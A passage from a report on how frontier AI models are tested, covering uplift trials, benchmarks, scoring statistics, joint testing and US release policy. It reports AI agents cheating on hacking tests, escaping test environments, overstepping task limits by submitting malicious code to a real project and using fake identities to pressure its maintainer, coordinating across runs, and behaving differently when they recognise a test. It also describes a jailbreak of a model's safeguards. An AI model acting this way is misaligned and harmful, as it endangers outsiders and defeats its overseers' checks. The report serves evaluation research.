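| Search plus the new model | 80 of 160 | 50% |

The new model's uplift over search is 20 points, with a 95% range of about 9 to 31. Under the agreed rule, the developer has to add the stricter screening. If the partners had chosen the open model as the comparison, the uplift would have been 7.5 points, and the developer would not have had to do anything.

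The second estimate is also very uncertain, ranging from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 18, so the study can't rule out an uplift of 15 points even over the open model. A more cautious rule would require screening unless the study ruled out an uplift that large. Under that rule, the developer would add screening whichever comparison the partners had chosen. The partners therefore need to decide in advance what to do about an uncertain result.

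The trial shows only that the model helps novices plan simple, harmless experiments. It doesn't establish whether the novices could carry out their plans or whether the model would help as much with dangerous work. To check the first, the partners could have some of the novices follow their plans in a teaching laboratory.

It is also slow and expensive. The partners must supervise 480 people for three hours each. If each scientist spends 20 minutes on a plan, the first round of marking alone takes 320 hours. Few testers could do this for every new model, so testers often put questions to the model directly instead.

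### DualChem

DualChem, a benchmark of this cheaper kind, has 600 questions about dual-use chemistry, meaning chemical knowledge that can be used for both good and harm. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, published it on 28 October 2026 as the first result of a research agreement with the US centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts selected the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

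Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They generally scored about 50%, and the best scored roughly 67%. If the questions are a fair sample of the subject, chance alone would move a score of 67% by only about four points either way. DualChem can therefore separate the best models from typical ones, and it leaves room for future models to improve.

Scale also examined whether the models recognised risky questions. The models' ratings of how serious a question was differed significantly from experts' ratings. Even when a model flagged a question as potentially dual-use, it still usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

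This finding about safeguards is useful, but answering a dual-use question isn't necessarily a mistake, because most people who ask how to make a compound may well be chemists with an ordinary reason. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) acknowledges that developers have to balance better safeguards against the loss of beneficial uses.

Scale describes DualChem as a way to measure uplift, but DualChem accuracy scores, like other exam scores, are weak evidence of how much a model would help a novice. They would be better evidence if models with higher scores also helped novices more in a trial like the one with yeast.

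Scale holds back DualChem's test data so that models can't train on it. Beam's developer instead used WMDP-Chem, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry. Any laboratory can run the same version and check Beam's score, but a model may have seen the questions during training. A high DualChem score is more likely to reflect real ability, but outsiders need help from Scale or the government to check it.

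Keeping the questions secret protects a test only partly, because an evaluator normally has to send them to the developer's servers to test a commercial model, and the developer may be able to see them. Contracts can forbid the developer to keep or use them. NIST seems to think secrecy is worth the effort, since PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes another NIST programme that uses blind test data, starting with models that handle images as well as text.

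The link between the partnership and DualChem is unusually clear. The government chose chemistry as the subject, its experts helped decide the scope and the categories of question, and Scale contributed its experience of building tests. Strictly speaking, this was not joint testing, because Scale did not make the models. Scale has less reason than a frontier developer to want those models to look safe, although Meta, which builds such models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. DualChem shows that a government can produce a benchmark with an evaluation company, but it is weaker evidence that this would work with a company whose own product is being tested.

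The partners published DualChem 20 months after signing the agreement. Scale says it could repeat the process in other fields, and a second benchmark might go faster. But if each benchmark takes nearly as long, the partners will need to write questions for models much more capable than those available when they start.

### Inspect

In 2024, the British institute released Inspect, a free, open-source program that automates part of the testing process. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for getting the model's answers and a method of scoring them. Inspect then sends the tasks to the model, scores the answers and saves a log.

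Writing a test as code forces the tester to make choices that a written description can leave vague. "Give the model three attempts" could mean that one success is enough, that the model needs two, or that the score is the average of all three. The program can't run until the tester picks one. A second laboratory can then run the same code instead of guessing what the first laboratory meant.

The Network recommends that testers use software of this kind, and names Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as examples. Both include many public benchmarks, so new testers don't have to write everything from scratch and are less likely to introduce errors.

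METR decided to replace its own testing software with Inspect, and the non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute helped UK AISI create a public collection of tests that run on it. This is better evidence of outside use than exists for Singapore's Veritas toolkit, though there is no good count of how many laboratories use Inspect regularly. Inspect is not universal, and Beam's developer ran its chemistry test with another open-source program, the Language Model Evaluation Harness.

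Inspect records results precisely, but a score is still meaningless if the test's questions are irrelevant or its answer key is wrong. Shared software can also spread mistakes. If a scoring program rejects correct answers because of how a model formats them, every laboratory that uses it may report the same low score, and their agreement will make the score look more trustworthy than it is.

UK AISI built Inspect mainly as a tool for its own evaluations, and there is little public evidence of what frontier developers contributed. A public body may have made something useful to outsiders here without needing a joint trial, much as aviation authorities did with SORA.

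### How usable they are

The table judges each document or tool by the five conditions for a usable protocol.

| | Outsiders can run it | Results repeat | Measures what it claims to | A decision depends on it | Somebody maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | They can follow it | Not shown | Depends on the benchmark | No | Unclear, still a draft |
| The Network's guide | They can follow it | Not shown | Depends on the benchmark | No | Unclear |
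| NIST SP 2400-801 | Too early to say | Too early to say | Too early to say | No | Draft open for comment |
| DualChem | Only with help | Not shown | Partly | None announced | Unclear |
| Inspect | Yes | Helps | Depends on the test | No | Yes, UK AISI |

AI 800-2 and the Network's guide are instructions for writing a protocol, so two laboratories could follow either one carefully and still run different tests. A tester could plan with both guides, get the DualChem questions from Scale and run them in Inspect. The result would be close to a full protocol for chemistry knowledge, though testers would still have to agree on the settings.

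That protocol would still not tie any score to an action. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make policy decisions. Neither the government nor any developer appears to have said publicly what it would do if a model scored 80% on DualChem. Scale can't decide that by improving the questions, and a developer that waits for the score before choosing a threshold will be tempted to set it just above its own model's result.

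## Whether different testers get the same result

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards to any model that scores 65% or more on a test. Its own staff measure 62%, and a government institute measures 68%. Before either concludes that the other made a mistake, they should work out how much the results of two careful laboratories would differ by chance.

### How far chance can move a score

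In February 2026 NIST published AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmark results. It separates two quantities that testers often report as one percentage. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the test could have included. A firm whose customers always ask the same 200 questions needs the benchmark accuracy, but an official who wants to know how well a model answers chemistry questions in general needs the generalised accuracy, because any 200 questions are only a sample of the subject.

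Suppose a model attempts each of a test's 200 questions five times. Each attempt has a 90% chance of success on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, so the model's expected score is 60%.

For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from chance in each attempt. The variance of one attempt is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on the easier questions and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on the harder ones, or 0.15 on average. Over 1,000 attempts, the standard error is √(0.15 / 1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 2.4 points either way.

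An estimate of generalised accuracy also depends on which questions the tester drew. Each question's chance of success is 30 points above or below the average, which adds a variance of 0.3² = 0.09 between questions. Variation among the five attempts at each question adds 0.15 / 5 = 0.03. The standard error is therefore √(0.12 / 200), or about 2.4 points, and the margin of error doubles to 4.8 points.

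Repeating the same questions has limited benefit. Even with unlimited attempts at the same 200 questions, the margin of error for generalised accuracy would be about 4.2 points. Using the 1,000 attempts on 1,000 different questions would reduce it to about 3 points, but writing good questions takes much more work than rerunning old ones.

The margin for the difference between two laboratories' scores is √2 times the margin for a single score. Chance will rarely put the two scores more than about 3.4 points apart if both laboratories use the same 200 questions, or about 6.8 points if each draws its own. The gap between 62% and 68% would therefore suggest a difference in procedure if the developer and the institute had used the same questions, but chance could explain it if they had not.

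NIST also demonstrates a method that is common in other fields but rare among AI evaluators, the generalised linear mixed model. A simple version is:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aᵢ + bⱼ, where bⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here pᵢⱼ is the chance that model i answers question j correctly, aᵢ is the model's ability and bⱼ is how easy the question is. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which keeps every predicted chance between 0 and 1. The statistical model is "mixed" because it treats each ability as a fixed quantity to estimate and the questions as random draws from a larger collection, whose easiness has variance σ².

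In the example, the log-odds are about 2.2 for the easier questions and −0.85 for the harder ones, so a is about 0.68 and b is about 1.52 or −1.52. A question midway between them in difficulty would have a 66% chance of success, although the average chance is 60%. To estimate generalised accuracy, the tester therefore has to average the predicted chances over questions of every difficulty instead of using the chance for the middle question.

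NIST's *New Report*, which announces AI 800-3, describes a trial of the method on 22 frontier models and three public benchmarks. The method's estimates of generalised accuracy were close to those from simpler methods, but with narrower margins of error. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider class of questions these represent, so a buyer with slightly different questions might find the ranking reversed.

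The method also provides information that an average score doesn't. The models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of tasks, one about reading tables and the other about logical arguments. They performed more consistently across repeated attempts at a table question than at a logic question, but some table questions were much harder than others.

However, this method requires more assumptions. The equation assumes that the questions' difficulties follow a bell curve, but in the example above they fall into two clumps. A tester who plots the estimated difficulties should notice this, and NIST counts the chance to check assumptions as one of the method's advantages.

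Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that defence testers already use mixed-effects models to allow for differences between test days. AI institutes could do the same for differences between laboratories by adding a term cₗ for laboratory l to the right-hand side of the equation. The spread of that term would show how much results differ between laboratories after allowing for the models and the questions. Estimating that spread would require several laboratories to run the same questions on the same models.

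### The International Network's joint exercises

The International Network has come closest to this. It ran three joint testing exercises in 2024 and 2025.

In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The tests covered general academic knowledge, answering from a supplied text without inventing facts, and performance in several languages. Llama was a convenient choice because anyone can download it, so no institute needed Meta's permission.

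For the second exercise, in February 2025, Singapore's institute led tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Both people and an AI model marked the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI marker both varied between languages and types of harm. The participants concluded that they needed translations suited to each culture and clearer instructions for human markers.

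The third exercise, which UK AISI announced in July 2025, tested AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking, using tasks from public benchmarks. The institutes focused more on problems with the testing methods than on the models' scores.

No one has yet published a good figure for how much the institutes' scores differ when they run the same test. The multilingual exercise could not easily provide one, because institutes mostly handled their own countries' languages. If Japanese markers find 12% of answers unsafe and Kenyan markers find 20%, the model may be less safe in Kiswahili, the Kenyan markers may be stricter, or the Kiswahili versions of the prompts may be more provocative.

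The institutes could separate these explanations by sharing some of the work. Two teams of Japanese speakers at different institutes could mark the same 300 answers to isolate the effect of the markers. Each team could then run the model again and mark the other's output to show the effect of the settings and hosting. This work would be tedious and produce no new findings about any model, but it would be more useful for writing a standard than testing another ten languages.

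In July 2026, UK AISI published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which it had carried out jointly with the US centre. The assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Because the two institutes worked together, it doesn't show whether each would have reached that conclusion alone.

The Network has since put more effort into written guidance. It agreed on some practices for automated tests after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Members were still raising open questions about how to evaluate agents when they met again in Seoul in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

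### Agents that don't repeat themselves

A laboratory may not be able to repeat its own result on an agent. In the example with 200 questions, a second run with one attempt at each would probably score close to 60% again, but the two runs would match on only about 70% of the individual questions. The chance of a match is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% on the easier questions and 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% on the harder ones.

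The researchers at Princeton University who want NIST to require repeated runs have studied this in detail. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues divide reliability into four parts and measure them in twelve ways:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness is how well it copes when the conditions change.
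- Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is whether it keeps to set limits, and how much harm it does when it doesn't.

The result on robustness is the most relevant to joint testing. Agents often coped well with real technical failures, such as a service timing out, but could fail when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. So if two institutes each write their own instructions for the same task, they may be giving the agent different tests. They need to share the exact prompts, preferably with several wordings of each, so that they can measure how much the wording affects the results.

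Most agents were also poor at distinguishing the tasks they would complete correctly from those they would fail. Average scores don't show how serious the failures are, either. On a benchmark of customer service tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which an accuracy score counts the same as a badly formatted answer. Researchers at Princeton University suggest that an agent with 90% accuracy might be good enough to help a person but not to work alone.

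The researchers call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. The models in the study came out between early 2024 and late 2025, and the best current models are much more capable, so the individual scores are out of date. A tester can still apply the same twelve measures to a new model.

### Leaked answers and blind tests

Agreement between laboratories can also be misleading. If a model's true success rate on a subject is 60%, but it has memorised the answers to 50 of a test's 200 questions, it will score about 70%, and every laboratory that runs the test will get about the same score. The best check is to write 200 new questions of the same kind. The model's score would then fall to about 60%, a larger drop than the seven or so points that chance would usually explain.

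Agents can also cheat while the test is running. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into another company's systems to cheat on a hacking test (CNAS, *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot*, 2026). An agent that cheats may show impressive hacking, but its score doesn't measure the skill the test was designed for. Testers have to read the transcripts to detect the cheating.

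NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation programme on 27 July 2026 to address leaked questions through blind testing, using data that developers can't see. According to PYMNTS, the programme has two tracks. In one, researchers and other experts can contribute original data and tasks, and NIST tests leading models on them and tells the contributors how the models compare. In the other, developers can submit their models for testing on the growing collection. NIST supplies the data, measures and scoring, so every model in the programme gets the same test. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the programme covers selected areas.

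Because blind testing is secret, fewer people can find mistakes. If the answer key contains an error, NIST and the contributor may be the only ones who ever see it. Outsiders also can't judge whether the questions suit the stated purpose. For example, if a hospital contributes X-rays all from one brand of scanner, a high score may be weak evidence of how well a model would perform at other hospitals.

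A blind programme run by one body also has no second tester, so if NIST scored every model in the same wrong way, its results would still look consistent.

NIST could reduce these drawbacks without revealing the questions it still uses. It could publish old questions as it retires them, as exam boards do, and let a second laboratory run the current ones under a confidentiality agreement. It could also use a mixed model to estimate the difficulty of each hidden question and publish the estimates. A question that the strongest AI models fail and the weakest pass may well have a wrong answer key, and anyone could spot that pattern without reading the question.

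### Saturation and weak elicitation

Keeping a test secret doesn't stop it from becoming too easy. By spring 2026, two models, the second of them OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had completed one of UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks. A better model might finish the attack faster or more often, but it can't get any further.

The institute also found that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. If models can complete two-hour tasks today and that length doubles every four months, they will be able to complete a test's longest task, at 16 hours, in a year. The joint chemistry benchmark from the previous section took longer than that to produce, at 20 months.

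Near the top of the scale, mistakes in the test affect scores more than differences between models do. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 97%, and one that scores 99% has probably been exposed to the key.

Weak elicitation makes scores too low, by amounts that differ between laboratories. Standard tests of agents limit how much computing a model can use on a task. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising these limits changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. In separate work with the testing company Irregular, it found that testers need to give recent models large budgets of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, to see how well they can hack.

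Two laboratories can use the same tasks, prompts and model and still disagree because one can spend more. The poorer laboratory's result still describes what the model can do for an attacker with that budget. Under a useful protocol, testers would report scores at several budgets. If the success rate rises from 30% to 45% to 60% as the budget doubles twice, the model had clearly not reached its limit when the tester stopped spending.

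### The July 2026 incident

A protocol also has to specify the computers, network connections and monitoring around the model. UK AISI learned this in July 2026, when agents it was testing acted against people who were not involved in the test.

UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent tries to reach a protected piece of data. It tested seven models in 122 runs. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run.

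In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it. Anthropic described the behaviour as severe overreach and dishonesty, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

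UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and the models did not break out of the test environment. The developers' filters against hacking were off. UK AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within the agent's limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

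The institute had accepted the risks of giving earlier models internet access, and it acknowledges that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring detected the data afterwards, but nobody was watching the agents' actions as they happened.

The incident also meant that the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but the true uncertainty is larger. Testers need to reset, between runs, everything an agent can reach, which is impossible if it can reach the whole internet.

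UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It then restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs the tests and their environments, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work. It had also promised to check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute also searched old transcripts containing nearly four million messages for similar behaviour, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported.

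The new controls make old and new scores harder to compare. If a model scores 50% on a range where its predecessor scored 60%, it may be worse at hacking, or it may have lacked tools that its predecessor could download. The institute could check by running one older, less capable model under both set-ups, with a safe copy of the common tools in place of the open internet. Comparing the two scores would show how much the controls had changed the test.

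Anthropic had found the opposite mistake in tests built by one of its evaluation partners. The instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth, in transcripts with internet access that the first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

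A written protocol is therefore poor evidence of what a laboratory ran. Testers should check the network from inside the test environment before the model starts, and record the result with the score. The Australian government, for example, has published this kind of advice in *Securing AI testing environments*.

### Models that recognise a test

After the incident, UK AISI and Anthropic shared their findings but wrote separate reports, which they published on 23 October. These reports are unusually good evidence on whether two testers reach the same conclusion, because both studied the same model and transcripts. METR is to carry out an independent review.

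Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation for UK AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They stopped the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they let the model continue, with another program supplying realistic responses in place of the internet.

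Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 pieces of added evidence. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples (12%). With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%.

The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 directly. With enough added evidence, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the task, yet it attacked when it returned to work. A laboratory that tested it with a questionnaire would have called it safe, while one that watched it work would have called it dangerous. The wording of the question also affected the result. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked after saying that it would cause harm, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap between their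 answers and their actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 varied simulated scenarios in which an agent had a hacking task with a stated target. They recorded how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than the target, and how often it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fake.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fake |
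|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Some of these rates could be too low. Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit before it finished, and might have attacked more often in longer tests. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not attack, it was mostly because they expected practical obstacles, so an easier scenario could also have produced more attacks.

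GPT-6 Astra's 32% result is hard to interpret because the model nearly always recognised the simulation. It may have attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt, in which case the test overstates the danger. The attacks still broke the limits of the task. A model's belief that it is in a simulation is also a weak excuse, since in July Mythos 5 described real people as simulated.

A model that recognises a test of its behaviour creates the opposite error, because it may behave well only while it thinks it is being checked. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it answered correctly 45% of the time. Anthropic's later models attacked far less, but they also recognised the purpose of the test much more often. Both measures rely on what a model writes, so a model could notice a test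 without showing it.

Testers can't easily hide the signs that a model is being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated environments had worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of the people running it and a timeline of some of its research, despite attempts to conceal them. More realistic tests would help, but testers gave agents internet access precisely to make the tests realistic.

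UK AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the better behavior to training. Another laboratory could rerun all 100 scenarios and get 0% for Opus 5.5 again without learning which explanation is right.

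## What the results decide in law and at release

Even a score that every laboratory can reproduce has no effect unless someone acts on it. The main US attempt to tie a frontier model test to an action is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

### From a hacking score to a 30-day review

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury and the departments of defence and homeland security 60 days to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. It also calls for a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, but the wording doesn't quite make clear whether the director sets the threshold, decides each model's status, or both. The Federation of American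 Scientists reads it as both. NIST has only a consulting role.

A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

A high score therefore leads to an early examination, but the order attaches no consequence to the findings. A developer could receive an alarming result on day 30 and release the model to its partners on day 31. The unpublished framework that implements the order may add consequences.

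Chance can decide whether a model near the threshold is covered. Suppose the benchmark has 100 independent tasks and covers any model that solves at least 60. A model that solves 57% of such tasks in the long run has about a 30% chance of reaching 60, and one that solves 63% has almost a 25% chance of falling short. Missing a dangerous model is probably worse than examining a harmless one. Officials could therefore reasonably cover any model whose margin of error reaches 60, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

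The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers may decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to identify the risks. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards lasted about three months, so a 30-day review looks short for anything beyond a capability test.

Under the order's express terms, its section on frontier models doesn't authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. But this limit applies only to that section, and agencies keep their powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models.

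### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official said the administration had finalised the tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. The next day, officials went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The White House planned to give the details only to companies that take part (Axios, 2026, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House still had not published the framework.

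In late August the NSA's deputy director would not even say which companies had joined the programme, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. It sued four agencies on 1 September to enforce that request, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The first response came within two weeks and ran to 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them beyond the names of two senior officials involved in the discussions. The Information reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director later withheld the key documents.

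In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. British testers had good reason to want an answer to the second question because they had lost early access to several models the month before.

There are good reasons to classify the benchmark. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also keeps the tasks out of training data and the scores away from criminals.

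These reasons apply to the tasks and perhaps the scores. They are much weaker for the framework, which is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and the choice of partners. The order classifies only the benchmarking process. Britain's financial regulator published its criteria for entering the sandbox without exposing any firm's secrets, and the White House could do something similar.

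Hickok also objects that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to GAO, the auditor that exposed the FAA's neglect of its drone data. If the NSA set a poor threshold, outsiders might not notice for years.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the defence department appoint centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors. Security agencies would make the final decision, much as federal agencies do when they authorise cloud services after an outside assessment. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital or a small bank could see whether it qualifies.

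This would probably help with technical mistakes, since an assessor with the right clearance could find a wrong answer key or a badly configured test network. The centres also have secure buildings and experienced staff, which should limit the extra cost and delay. However, they already work under contracts with the defence department, which includes the NSA, so they may be more independent of AI developers than of the agency whose work they would check.

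### Two releases in the summer of 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

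The evidence behind this decision came from Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

If Anthropic is right, Amazon had found a hole in the safeguards but not a new danger. Amazon's report had the same weakness as an uplift study without a control group. This conclusion obviously suits Anthropic, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities as ordinary. Officials may have been more worried about future jailbreaks than about this one.

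Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The US centre tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later.

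This is the closest public example of a government test changing a release. The centre's findings may well have helped persuade the Commerce Department, but Anthropic had also changed the product and offered the government earlier access, dedicated staff and computing power. In his letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited progress in the negotiations and the company's commitment to work on security assessments. Officials have not published a score or named a level that Fable 5 had to reach. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what steps had satisfied the government.

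The centre's view that the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong is also awkward for the government. If that view is right, the test result was an argument against imposing the controls.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners, the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that the company said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

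The US centre carried out more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The company released the model widely on 9 July. A source described this as a green light from the administration, but a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The test results are secret here too. OpenAI had said from the start that it expected wider availability within weeks, and it released the model widely after 13 days. The tests may have brought the date forward, pushed it back or made no difference.

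Capability scores also don't clearly explain which models officials restricted. According to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June, and the model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, and rivalled Mythos. It met much less political resistance than Mythos. OpenAI had aimed it at security companies and researchers, which may partly explain the difference, but no published rule confirms this.

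### Is it a licence?

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to licensing without authority from Congress. The left-leaning think tank accepts that the restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate, but says that no developer who saw them can treat a later request as truly voluntary. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which supports the argument.

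The order creates no licence, as the White House says, but a developer that had just watched the government take a competitor's best model off the market would have been reckless to ignore a request about its own. The arrangement also lacks the written criteria and right to appeal a refusal that a licensing system normally has. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, called the approach "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

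This makes evaluation protocols less useful. If officials had restricted Fable 5 for exceeding a stated score, other developers could have run the same test before their own launches. Instead, they learned that a competitor's report might be enough to trigger a ban.

Anthropic has proposed something more systematic. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, with four criteria:

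- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different attacks it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale would give officials a reason to cite whether or not they act. But the first criterion has the same weakness as comparing each new model only with open models: if existing tools keep improving, every jailbreak could look minor. The companies also need to decide how to combine the four scores and what response each total requires. So far, Anthropic has promised an immediate response only to the most severe class.

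### Europe's three requirements

The EU also lets developers release models without its prior approval, but it imposes binding duties on them. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Hardly any complete protocols of this kind exist, so the law depends on work that standards bodies and testing institutes have yet to finish.

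In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that gives developers more detail. Signing it is voluntary, and it is one way to show compliance, a little like a means of compliance for drones. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance another way. The code's chapter on safety and security requires evaluations to have three qualities.

Internal validity means that a result is correct for the test itself and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 200 hacking tasks, or 30%. The tester then discovers that a broken download link caused 40 of the failures. On the other 160 tasks, the agent's score is 37.5%.

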